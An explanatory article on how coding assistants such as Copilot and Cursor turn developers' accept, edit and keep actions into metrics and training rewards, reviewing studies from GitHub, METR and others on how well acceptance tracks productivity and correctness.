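# Training coding assistants on what users accept, edit and keep

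## How a developer's keypress becomes a training signal

A coding assistant is a program that writes or changes code for a programmer. It runs on a language model, which learns to predict text by training on very large amounts of writing and code. GitHub Copilot and the assistant in Anysphere's Cursor both work inside the code editor, so they can record what the programmer does with each piece of code they propose. Programmers accept some proposals and reject others, and they later rewrite or delete part of what they accepted. This feedback is an implicit signal because the company gets it from the programmer's ordinary work, without asking for a rating.

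Companies use these records to judge their products, and some also train models on them. GitHub announced in March 2026 that from 24 April it would train on interaction data from people on its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. The programme excludes Business and Enterprise customers. The data GitHub may collect includes the outputs a user accepts or modifies, the code around the cursor, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Apart from the ratings, most of this data is not explicit feedback.

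### Three kinds of assistance

What a company can record depends on how its assistant shows code to the user. Inline completion is the simplest case. As the developer types, the editor suggests the rest of a line or a whole block in grey text at the cursor. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, Tab inserts the text, Escape dismisses it, and another shortcut takes only the next word. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, defines a completion as a strict continuation of the code before the cursor, so it can add to the developer's code but not change it.

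A next edit suggestion can propose a change away from the cursor. When a developer adds a parameter to a function, for example, the assistant may suggest the matching change in the lines that call it. The Microsoft teams use the term only for edits between two lines above the cursor and five lines below it, and they class anything farther away, in the same file or another, as long-distance. Completion still accounts for more than 70% of the occasions for an edit in their system, and users dismiss next edit suggestions more readily than grey text at the cursor. In VS Code, the first press of Tab moves the cursor to the proposed edit, and the second accepts it.

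A coding agent takes an instruction in plain language and carries out many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor's own agent model is called Composer. An agent's user usually gets a finished change, rather than approving each line as it appears, and then keeps it, undoes it, or writes back to complain.

### From shown to committed

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) describes how GitHub's researchers tracked inline completions. An opportunity is a moment when the software judges that a suggestion might fit (when the cursor is not in the middle of a word, say). The shown rate is the share of opportunities at which the user sees a suggestion, and the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that the user accepts. The researchers then checked the accepted text after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds.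 They counted it as unchanged if every character remained, and as mostly unchanged if the edit distance was less than 33%. Edit distance is the number of single characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the old text into the new. They looked beyond the keypress because a developer who accepts a suggestion and then finds it wrong has wasted time both reading and deleting it.

Suggestions that nobody accepts are harder to interpret. VS Code's API distinguishes rejected suggestions, which require an explicit action by the user, from ignored ones. When a suggestion is ignored, the editor also records whether another suggestion replaced it and whether the user typed something that didn't match it. An ignored suggestion may have been bad, or the user may have been typing too fast to read it.

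Anyone who trains on these events has to decide how to count a suggestion the user doesn't respond to. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains how the open-source reinforcement learning project re-created Cursor's training method on a freely available plugin. Its version reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a refusal when the user makes some other edit or ten seconds pass without a Tab. If a developer takes eleven seconds to accept a suggestion, the plugin has already reported a refusal. A twenty-second limit would produce different training data from the same behaviour.

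For agents, by contrast, inaction often counts as acceptance. JetBrains, which makes code editors for professional programmers, counts every line an agent added or removed as accepted unless the user discards it or rolls it back. A developer who ignores the output is therefore recorded as rejecting it under RLinf's rule for completions but accepting it under JetBrains' rule for agents. Acceptance figures from different companies can therefore measure quite different things.

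The editor Zed logs whether the user accepted or rejected an agent's edits, how many lines the edits involved and how long the agent took, according to Zed's *Agent Metrics*. Cursor stores a signature of every line that its completion model or agent suggests, then compares it with the lines in the user's commits, which are snapshots of the project that a developer deliberately saves in its history, according to Cursor's *Usage Analytics*. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports two measures of how users respond to Composer: whether the agent's edit persists in the codebase, and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. Most exchanges with the agent are short, so this feedback tends to arrive within an hour of the edit.

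### Models, targets and rewards

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. JetBrains' completion model, Mellum, has four billion of them. Training changes the weights, which changes the probabilities. Engineers also call the model a policy when they view it as a rule for choosing actions. For example, with the cursor at a particular point in a file, the policy might propose one line with probability 0.6, a different line with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.1.

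In supervised fine-tuning, engineers give the model a situation together with the output they want and adjust the weights to make that output more probable. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained the model of the same name by cutting a meaningful piece, such as the body of a function or a loop, out of existing source files and having the model write the missing piece from the code on either side. This training doesn't use user approval, because the target is code that some programmer had already written.

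In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, some process gives it a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more probable and outputs with low rewards less so. Cursor does this with a policy gradient, a method that adjusts these probabilities directly. The reward only grades the model's output, so training doesn't need a target that specifies what the model should write. Training therefore reinforces anything that raises the reward, whether or not anyone intended it.

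### Four uses of one event

The signal is attractive mostly because it is plentiful and cheap. Jain (2025) writes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's completion model handles over 400 million requests a day, whereas most other providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label outputs. The signal also comes from real projects, which often lack tests for the code in question, and from real users, whom Jackson and colleagues consider the hardest part of a coding environment to simulate.

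Companies put a single event, such as a press of Tab, to four different uses. The mildest is to count the events as a product metric and compare two versions of the assistant. Pavlichenko and colleagues compared JetBrains' cloud completion with a much smaller model that runs on the user's machine. For Python, the acceptance rate was 26% with the local model and 34% with the cloud one. For Go, the acceptance rate was lower with the cloud model (38% against 42%), but developers wrote a larger share of their code with the help of completion (46% against 37%). These are JetBrains' own figures from its own users, and the Go result suggests that neither measure should be read alone.

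The event can also be a label for training a filter. A separate, usually small, model learns from past events to predict whether the user will accept a suggestion, and the editor hides suggestions with a low score. Copilot had something like this in 2022, with a cut-off at 15%, although Jain could only guess what GitHub had trained the score to predict. This filter changes how much of the underlying model's writing the user sees, but not what the model writes.

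When a developer's recorded action is used as a training target, the model learns to reproduce it. For *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Microsoft's teams replayed recordings of editing sessions in a simulated editor and took the developer's recorded action as the correct output. Automatic selection rules let through weak edits and threw out useful ones, so the teams had a language model judge the quality of each candidate before it entered the training set.

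The last use is as a reward. Cursor gives a positive reward to a suggestion the user accepts and a negative reward to one the user rejects, then sends the updated model back to users to collect the next batch of data. Microsoft's teams instead have a language model grade each output, using instructions they tuned against records of what users had accepted and dismissed.

A misread event does the least harm in a metric, where a person can still check it against other figures, and the most in a reward, where training reinforces whatever scored well. There is also a risk of circularity. GitHub justifies training on its customers' data by saying that training on data from Microsoft employees had already brought "meaningful improvements", but the only improvement it names is higher acceptance rates in several languages. That suggests the method gets users to accept more suggestions, but it doesn't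 show whether the code got any better.

### The age check

Suppose a developer is writing a function that decides who may buy a ticket from a shop that sells to anyone aged 18 or over. After the developer types the first line, the assistant proposes `return age > 18`, which should be `return age >= 18`. The proposed line turns away customers who are exactly 18, but the error is easy to miss because the line handles everyone else correctly. The developer presses Tab within a second, and the line is still there an hour later. The next day an 18-year-old complains, and the developer adds the equals sign.

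Here is how that episode scores, with 1 for success and 0 for failure:

| Measure | When the score is available | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | After 1 second | 1 |
| Unchanged at 30 seconds | After 30 seconds | 1 |
| Unchanged at 5 minutes | After 5 minutes | 1 |
| Unchanged the next day | After a day | 0 |
| Mostly unchanged the next day (edit distance under 33%) | After a day | 1 |
| Test that tries the age 18 | As soon as somebody runs it | 0 |
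| Test that tries only 17 and 30 | As soon as somebody runs it | 1 |

Every quick measure of the developer's behaviour counts the line as a success. Even a day later, the result depends on how small a change the rule can detect. The correction adds one character to a line of fifteen, an edit distance of about 7%, so the line would still pass under the tolerant rule that Ziegler and colleagues used for windows of up to ten minutes. GitHub now measures retained characters at 30 seconds and 5 minutes, and a count of that kind would include all fifteen both times. Tests can miss the mistake too, since a developer who misread the age requirement as "over 18" could easily write a test that doesn't check age 18.

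Waiting until the next day for evidence slows training. Jain says Cursor needs one and a half to two hours to release a new version of its completion model and gather data for the next training step. At that speed, the model could go through about ten rounds of training before the developer fixes the age check, and one of those rounds would have counted the accepted completion as a success. The fix is also ambiguous. If the shop had originally admitted only people over 18 and then relaxed its rule, the developer would have made the same edit to a line that was correct when the assistant wrote it.

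If an agent had written the faulty line as part of a larger change, the developer would not have needed to press a key to accept it. JetBrains' rule would count the line as accepted because the developer did not roll it back, and an hour without a complaint would look like satisfaction. If the developer committed the file that afternoon, comparing signatures, as Cursor does, would also find the line in the project's history.

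In the first of the four uses, the acceptance rate rises slightly. A filter gets one more example of a situation where a suggestion is worth showing, which is accurate as a prediction of what this user does. A model trained on accepted code as a target becomes slightly more likely to write `>` in such places. The same happens when acceptance is the reward. If a second developer in the same position got `>=` and also pressed Tab within a second, the two suggestions would earn the same reward, so nothing in the data would push the model towards `>=`, the correct one.

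Acceptance still gives some information about correctness, because some developers notice the mistake. If one in ten spots the missing equals sign and presses Escape, while nearly everyone accepts the correct version, then `>` is accepted about 90% of the time and `>=` close to 100%. Over enough requests, training on acceptance would come to favour `>=`. How much information acceptance gives depends on how many developers catch the mistake in the second or so before they press Tab.

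## GitHub Copilot in 2022: what acceptance rate was found to measure

In early 2022, Copilot was a free technical preview that mostly offered inline completions. It ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on public code. GitHub hoped to improve productivity but had no direct way to measure it, though it could count every time a user pressed Tab to accept a suggestion. Ziegler and colleagues therefore asked users how productive they felt and compared the answers with recorded behaviour. Acceptance rate matched the answers best, ahead of every measure of whether users kept the accepted code. The match was loose, though, and researchers who watched developers that year saw them press Tab for many reasons besides the code being right.

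### The survey and the usage records

The researchers emailed 17,420 users who had agreed to hear from GitHub and matched 2,047 replies (about 12% of those invited) to usage records for the four weeks up to 12 February. The paper's introduction gives 2,631 responses, presumably the count before matching.

In the survey, users rated twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot". Most of the others were about speed, frustration, mental effort and staying in the flow of work. The study measured perceived productivity as the average of the twelve ratings. Only one statement was about code quality, so a developer who felt faster and calmer while accepting subtly wrong code could still have scored high.

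Over the four weeks the average respondent saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504 of them, or 27%. Ten minutes after acceptance, 382 were at least mostly unchanged, including 241 that were still there character for character. So developers had altered or deleted more than half of the suggestions they accepted, usually not by much. An earlier Microsoft system, IntelliCode Compose, had a reported acceptance rate of 10%. Ziegler and colleagues attributed the gap to different kinds of completion or a different interface, and took it as a warning against using acceptance rates to judge a system's value.

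### Acceptance against retention

The researchers calculated a set of usage measures for each user, then correlated each measure with perceived productivity. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Usage measure, per user | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Accepted, as a share of shown (acceptance rate) | 0.24 |
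| Accepted per active hour | 0.21 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of shown | 0.21 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of shown | 0.17 |
| Characters accepted per active hour | 0.16 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of accepted | 0.06 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of accepted | 0.04 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes, as a share of accepted | 0.00 |

A suggestion has to be accepted before it can be kept, so any measure of retention that divides by suggestions shown also reflects the acceptance rate. Dividing by accepted suggestions instead isolates retention, and the relationship nearly disappears.

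Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with perceived productivity, but at 0.24 it accounts for only about 6% of the variation (0.24 squared is about 0.06). If both quantities followed bell curves, about 58 of every 100 users with an above-average acceptance rate would also report above-average productivity, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Adding the most useful second measure, the number of suggestions shown per hour, reduced the unexplained variation by only about a quarter of one percent.

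The researchers were surprised that retention did so poorly. They reasoned that a suggestion that serves as a template may be worth more than a correct but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. GitHub's *Research* (2022), the company's summary of the work, reports that developers didn't much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a suitable starting point. If one developer accepts 10 suggestions in 100 and keeps all of them, and another accepts 40 and rewrites half, the second may well have had more help despite the lower retention.

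That explanation fits the data, but the data can't establish it. The study correlated two things the same person did, and somebody who likes Copilot may both accept more suggestions and rate it higher. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a small trial in which developers liked Copilot but didn't finish their tasks any faster. They also point out that a developer whose faulty Tab key accepts 80% of suggestions would probably not be more productive.

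The researchers also warned that a company could raise its acceptance rate without improving the code it suggests. If Copilot cut each suggestion in half and offered the two parts in turn, most people who accepted the whole would accept both halves. If all of them did, and users had accepted 27 of 100 whole suggestions, they would now refuse 73 first halves and accept 27 first halves and 27 second halves. That makes 54 acceptances out of 127 suggestions, or 43%, for the same code. The researchers thought acceptance rate was good enough for comparing small changes to a model, but not as the only test of quality, particularly when the way the product works has also changed.

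### Who accepts, and when

The 27% acceptance rate comes from survey respondents, who accepted a slightly higher share of suggestions than Copilot's users as a whole. Among all users in the United States, the rate averaged 21.2% during weekday working hours, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 23.5% on weekends.

The researchers fitted a model to separate the time of a suggestion from the user's habits, and found that the time itself mattered very little. People who did most of their coding on weekdays had lower acceptance rates whenever they worked. People also accepted less when they coded outside their usual hours, so a weekday programmer accepted less than usual on a Saturday.

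Acceptance rates were also higher for JavaScript and Python than for TypeScript, the most common language in the data. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a language model has more to add in languages without type declarations, because older completion tools work by deduction from declared types and are weaker without them. Acceptance rate explained only a small share of perceived productivity, and language accounted for only 17% of that share.

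### Accepting what looks right, and accepting a draft

Usage logs don't record why a programmer accepted a suggestion. For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, 15 from universities and 5 from industry, think aloud while working on a task for 20 to 40 minutes. They identified two modes of using Copilot. In acceleration, the programmer already knows what to write and uses Copilot to write it faster. In exploration, the programmer isn't sure how to proceed and uses Copilot to find out. Participants spent a total of 104.7 minutes interacting with Copilot in acceleration and 248.6 in exploration, but this split is weak evidence about ordinary work because the researchers chose some of the tasks to be unfamiliar.

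Someone in acceleration mode may accept the end of a line in a fraction of a second. Participants checked these suggestions by looking for the function names, variable names and control structures they expected, which Barke and colleagues call pattern matching. One described comparing the literal shape of the text with a picture in their head. Quick checks like this catch a wrong function name fairly well, but they are much less likely to catch the faulty age check from the previous section, because `return age > 18` looks almost the same as the correct line.

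In exploration mode, people often accepted code they knew was wrong or incomplete because editing it was easier than starting from scratch. One participant accepted a 40-line block, saying it was "close enough to what I want that I can modify it". Another accepted a 15-line suggestion for handling messages, then deleted the contents of every branch and kept only the skeleton. At least five others did much the same. Some kept code they expected to need later. Each case is logged as an acceptance and then counted as a failure under a strict retention measure, even though the developer got what they wanted.

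Participants accepted some suggestions because Copilot seemed confident in them. One participant who didn't know Python's socket library opened the pane that lists up to ten alternatives, saw that they all called the same method, and accepted the first inline suggestion. But the alternatives all came from one model, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. Participants also tended to read the first alternative closely and skim the rest. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) reports on a related experiment by Oertel and colleagues, in which developers adopted better completions, without losing productivity, when the experimenters encouraged them to look past the first candidate.

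Participants who were excited about Copilot also often let it lead before they had tried the problem themselves. One of them made the least progress of anyone on the same task and later admitted to having been "a little too reliant on Copilot". This is a single case, but users like this could weaken the link between acceptance and productivity.

### Accepting now and checking later

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured what programmers do before and after responding to a Copilot suggestion. They gave 21 people at their own organisation a coding task of up to about 20 minutes with Copilot. Immediately afterwards, each participant watched a recording of the session and labelled every stretch between two logged events with one of twelve activities, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion or checking one.

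Checking suggestions took 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, while writing new functionality took about 14%. Activities specific to Copilot, including waiting for suggestions and editing them, took 51.5% in total. Participants saw 1,024 suggestions and accepted 34%, but individual rates ranged from 14.3% to 60.7%. The tasks were short, assigned and almost all in Python, and 11 of the 21 participants had never used Copilot before, so the time shares may not apply to experienced users working on their own projects.

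One of the twelve labels was for accepting a suggestion without fully checking it, with the intention of checking later. Participants used it 61 times, in sessions with about 350 acceptances between them. Mozannar and colleagues give two reasons for the habit:

- Copilot showed its suggestions in plain grey, and the editor coloured the code by syntax only after the user accepted it. Some people pressed Tab to be able to read the code properly.
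- Copilot sometimes wrote a block one line at a time. In one example it proposed a line that called a function which didn't exist yet and wrote that function a few suggestions later, so the developer couldn't judge the first line without accepting it and going on.

Suggestions that participants accepted unchecked were about as long as those they checked first, so length didn't explain why they deferred checking. Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted unchecked, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

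Deferred checking also distorts estimates of how carefully people read. Developers spent an average of 3.25 seconds on a deferred suggestion between its appearance and the keypress, or 15.21 seconds when the checking after the keypress is included. A fast Tab therefore doesn't necessarily mean the developer was careless, since they may judge the suggestion only after it has been logged as a success.

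For this reason Mozannar and colleagues argue that deferral inflates acceptance rates, and they recommend counting the accepted suggestions that survive for a set time, such as ten minutes. Ziegler and colleagues had found ten-minute survival to be one of the worst predictors of how productive people felt. They can both be right, because acceptance better reflects whether developers felt helped, while survival better reflects whether they still wanted the code once they had read it. Survival is therefore more useful to a company that wants its model to write correct code.

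### Why developers refuse good suggestions

None of these researchers ran the rejected suggestions to see how many were correct. They did record why people rejected suggestions, and most of the reasons were unrelated to errors.

- The developer was busy typing. Copilot logged a rejection whenever the user typed something that differed from the suggestion, whether or not the user had read it. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, participants accepted 80% of the suggestions that appeared while they were checking suggestions, and 7% of those that appeared while they were writing new functionality.
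- The developer was still explaining what he or she wanted. People often steered Copilot by writing a comment that described the code. They accepted only 10.7% of the 234 suggestions that appeared while they were writing such prompts, yet 81.3% of their attempts at prompting ended with an accepted suggestion.
- The suggestion was too long. One of Barke and colleagues' participants threw out a 16-line suggestion after four seconds. Others felt compelled to read long suggestions and lost their train of thought, and three of the 20 had switched Copilot off before the study because it distracted them.
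- The code took a different route. A participant who strongly preferred a recursive solution immediately rejected one that used a loop, although either can be correct.
- The developer didn't want to maintain code that he or she hadn't written. One participant, after struggling to find an error in generated plotting code, said that if Copilot might get it wrong he or she would rather make the mistake personally, and at least understand it.

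The first two reasons are mostly about timing, so the user could have accepted the same suggestion a few seconds later. A model trained on these rejections as evidence of bad code would learn the wrong thing.

### Newer evidence on what predicts acceptance

The 2022 figures describe an early model and an early interface. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with more than 400 developers at Zoominfo, a business-data company. They accepted 33% of suggestions and 20% of suggested lines. The rise from 27% can't be credited to a better model, because the developers and their code were different. If both Zoominfo figures are shares of the same pool of suggestions, the average accepted suggestion was about 40% shorter than the average one shown, which fits the complaints about length.

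The largest of the newer studies used only logs. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions from a large technology company's internal assistant, which 113 developers on 12 projects had accepted or rejected over six months. They compared accepted with rejected suggestions on dozens of features, which covered the recent history of the developer and the project, the suggestion itself, and the moment it appeared.

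The history features separated the two groups best. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects that had accepted a lot in the previous seven days. The length of the suggestion, its similarity to the code before it, the time it took to generate, and the day and hour made no significant difference. Apart from the history features, only the editor version was significant, with suggestions in older versions accepted more often. The company told the researchers that editor versions rose along with model versions, and it attributed the decline to models whose training data had fallen behind newer libraries. The version number could also reflect other changes over those six months, such as changes to the interface.

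Jiang and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict acceptance before the editor displays a suggestion. It was right 97.3% of the time on the last fifth of the data. That figure overstates the network's skill, because developers accepted only about one in ten of those suggestions, and always predicting a refusal would have been right about 90% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and refused suggestions, where guessing would score 50%, the network scored 92.2%. Removing the editor version lowered that score by 9.6 percentage points, and removing the developer's past acceptance ratio lowered it by 3.9, more than removing any other habit feature did.

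Of the network's twelve inputs, seven summarise the developer's recent history, four summarise the project's, and one is the editor version. It can therefore predict most decisions without any information about the suggested code. Developers may still consider the code. Jiang and colleagues think the deciding factor is how well a suggestion matches what the developer intends to write, which nobody can observe in advance. Some of their other conclusions go further than the data. For example, they recommend that assistants take more time to produce longer and better suggestions, because accepted suggestions went to developers whose past suggestions had been longer and had taken longer to generate. But neither the length nor the generation time of the individual suggestion made a significant difference.

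Raw acceptance rates are risky to compare because they depend partly on users' habits. If a company gives a new model to a team that usually accepts 20% of suggestions, and leaves the old one with a team that usually accepts 40%, the new model can be better and still have a lower acceptance rate. An A/B test deals with this by assigning users at random, but individual acceptances still aren't equally informative. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, one participant accepted 60.7% of suggestions and another accepted 14.3%. An acceptance from the first probably carries less information about the code than one from the second, but a reward that counts every acceptance the same ignores that difference.

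## Accepted code and correct code: what experiments found

Researchers can't tell from usage records alone whether accepted code worked, so they need a second measurement of the same work, such as the time a task took, a set of tests, or a review by someone who maintains the project. Several experiments since 2024 have included one. They found that developers accepted code they then had to repair, and that project maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written patches that had passed their tests. Tests and reviewers can also be wrong, so "correct" here means that the code does what the task asked, as far as the researchers could establish.

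### Accepting code and then repairing it

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks, mostly bug reports and feature requests, from large projects they had worked on for five years on average. Developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether AI was allowed. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They logged their own working time, including time spent answering reviewers, and usually recorded their screens.

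Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Without adjustment, the average time was 34% longer, but the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers corrected for that.

The developers did not notice the slowdown. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they expected to take 76 minutes with it, and after the study they believed they had taken 80. The times they logged came to 119. When GitHub's researchers validated acceptance rate in 2022, they compared it with developers' impressions of their own productivity.

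Cursor's analytics covered 13 of the 16 developers, who accepted less than 44% of what the assistant generated. The researchers didn't count how many accepted lines the developers later changed, so the evidence on rework comes from a survey and from the screen recordings:

- Every developer reported having to modify AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to clean it up.
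- Three-quarters said they read every line of it.
- On 44 tasks with usable recordings, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the assistant's output.

Developers also lost time on code they rejected. One spent at least an hour using AI to try to solve an issue, then reverted everything and wrote the change by hand.

The finished work was about as good with AI as without it, judging by the researchers' reading of the changes and the time developers needed after review. These projects have strict standards and their reviewers rarely let mistakes through, so the developers must have brought the assistant's code up to standard after accepting it. A reward given at acceptance would credit the model for code the developer was about to fix.

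### What METR's follow-up changes

The 19% figure describes tools from early 2025, and METR no longer treats it as current. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment that began in August 2025. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. Tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own establishes a speed-up.

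METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks AI would have helped with most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

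METR concludes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. However, it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. The same selection effect may have influenced the original trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes not wanting to risk a "no AI" assignment on important or daunting tasks.

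The acceptance rate of under 44% also comes from early-2025 models, and newer ones may do much better. The trial's more lasting result is that experienced developers overestimated how much an assistant had helped them. Nothing in the update suggests that this has stopped, and METR still warns that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable.

### Does the more accepted model help more?

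Because METR's developers chose their own tools, the trial can't show whether the model whose suggestions people accept more often is also the more useful one, which matters to any company that compares models by acceptance rate. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 243 people, most of them students, who worked on short programming tasks in a web editor for 35 minutes. Some had no AI, and the others had either inline completion from one of three models or a chat window with one of four. A task counted as solved if the participant's code passed private tests, and the assistant had the task description only if the participant typed it in.

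Participants without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. The table gives results for the three models that the researchers tested both as completion and as chat. The acceptance rates come from completion users only, while the time differences combine both groups.

| Model | Suggestions accepted | Time per task, against no AI | Helpfulness rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 10 seconds longer | 4.19 |
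| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 64 seconds shorter | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 78 seconds shorter | 5.09 |

People accepted CodeLlama-34b's suggestions least often and rated it lowest, but they finished tasks over a minute faster with it than others did with the smaller CodeLlama-7b. Choosing between the two models by acceptance rate would therefore have favored the one whose users took longer. Participants often complained that CodeLlama-34b's completions ignored the surrounding code or were in the wrong programming language, which may explain why they accepted so few.

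Mozannar and colleagues concluded that programmers' preferences don't follow their performance, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. GPT-3.5 came first on all three measures, so the only mismatch is in the order of the two CodeLlama models. The difference in acceptance between those two could be chance (p = 0.19), and so could CodeLlama-34b's time saving (p = 0.12). No group solved significantly more tasks than the people without AI. The experiment shows that ranking models by acceptance can give a different order from ranking them by time saved, but not how often this happens.

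RealHumanEval also checked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code, character for character, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b were kept more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which agrees with the time measurements. Retention was a poor predictor in GitHub's 2022 study, but that study compared users by how productive they felt, while RealHumanEval compared models by how long programmers took to finish tasks. All the models in the 2024 experiment are now several generations old, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

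### Patches that pass the tests and still get refused

For an agent, the nearest equivalent of pressing Tab is often a decision on a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainers review and either merge or send back. In March, METR (2026) published an experiment that recorded both test results and maintainers' decisions for the same patches. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. A model writes a fix for each issue, and automated tests grade it.

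Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of those issues. Five models wrote the patches, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches for the same set of issues, all of which the projects had merged. They did not know whether a patch came from a person or a model, and METR asked them to review as they normally would.

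The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the model scores 50%. After this correction, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

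Maintainers gave different kinds of reasons for refusing a patch that had passed:

- The patch didn't solve the problem, or contained a bug. Here the tests had missed an error that a reader caught.
- The patch solved the problem but broke other code.
- The code was verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. Such a patch may work perfectly well.

Maintainers may refuse a patch because the code is wrong or only because the project doesn't want it in that form. The mix of these reasons changed between models. Many more patches passed the tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed at the core task. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality. A company that looked only at the acceptance rate couldn't tell a change in correctness from a change in code quality.

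The maintainers accepted 68% of the 47 human-written patches that their projects had once merged. They refused about 15, although on average they judged these patches to be 90% of the way to something they could merge. The difference may come from personal taste or from standards that have changed since. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks. Whatever the cause, an expert's single yes or no on correct code is a noisy measurement.

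METR also had maintainers review 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid work. The sample is small, and the benchmark's creators had already had people screen out unfair tests. In a discussion of faults in coding benchmarks, OpenAI warns that tests from pull requests can be too strict because they were written to check one specific change, so they may fail a correct solution that works differently.

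The models in the experiment are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after the first review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems and does not claim the models were incapable of writing code that maintainers would merge.

### How long merged code lasts

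Whether code is kept looks like a better guide to its correctness than a single decision to accept it, because people have had time to find the faults. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source repositories. It followed each line from the merge of its pull request to the end of 2025, a period of at least five months. In that time, later commits changed or deleted 34.5% of the human lines and 24.1% of the lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. For Devin, which its maker offers as an autonomous software engineer, the figure was 38.0%.

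These percentages give each pull request the same weight, and weighting by line can give a very different result. The researchers give an example of 100 pull requests, one of which adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, while the other 99 add 10 lines each that nobody changes. The share of code modified is 91% if every line counts equally and 1% if every pull request does. Anyone who uses retention as a reward also has to choose how to weight it.

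Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) then tested how much such choices affect the result. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, they ran 88 versions of the comparison between agent and human code, varying how they tracked a line, what they counted as a modification and whether they compared code within the same repository. Half of the versions covered Devin and half covered the other agents, whose code came mostly from Copilot. For the other agents, agent code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 versions and less time in one, with no difference in the remaining 19. For Devin, there was no difference in 40 of 44 versions.

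Even a perfect measure of survival would not measure correctness, because people change code for many reasons. The researchers had three language models classify why each commit modified the code, and corrected the results against 618 commits that people had labelled by hand. About one in four of all the modifying commits fixed a defect, and the share was practically the same for agent and human code. Most of the rest extended or improved the code, or adapted it to changes around it. If the same share applies to lines, people would have changed about 24 of every 100 lines from the Copilot group, but only six because something was wrong. A reward for retention would penalise the other 18 as well.

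Early changes can be especially misleading. When Devin modified its own merged code, the median delay was 2.8 days. The researchers read 20 of these commits and found that 14 were part of the same work as the original pull request, such as the next step of a feature. A rule that treats quick changes as failures would penalize the agent for this normal progress.

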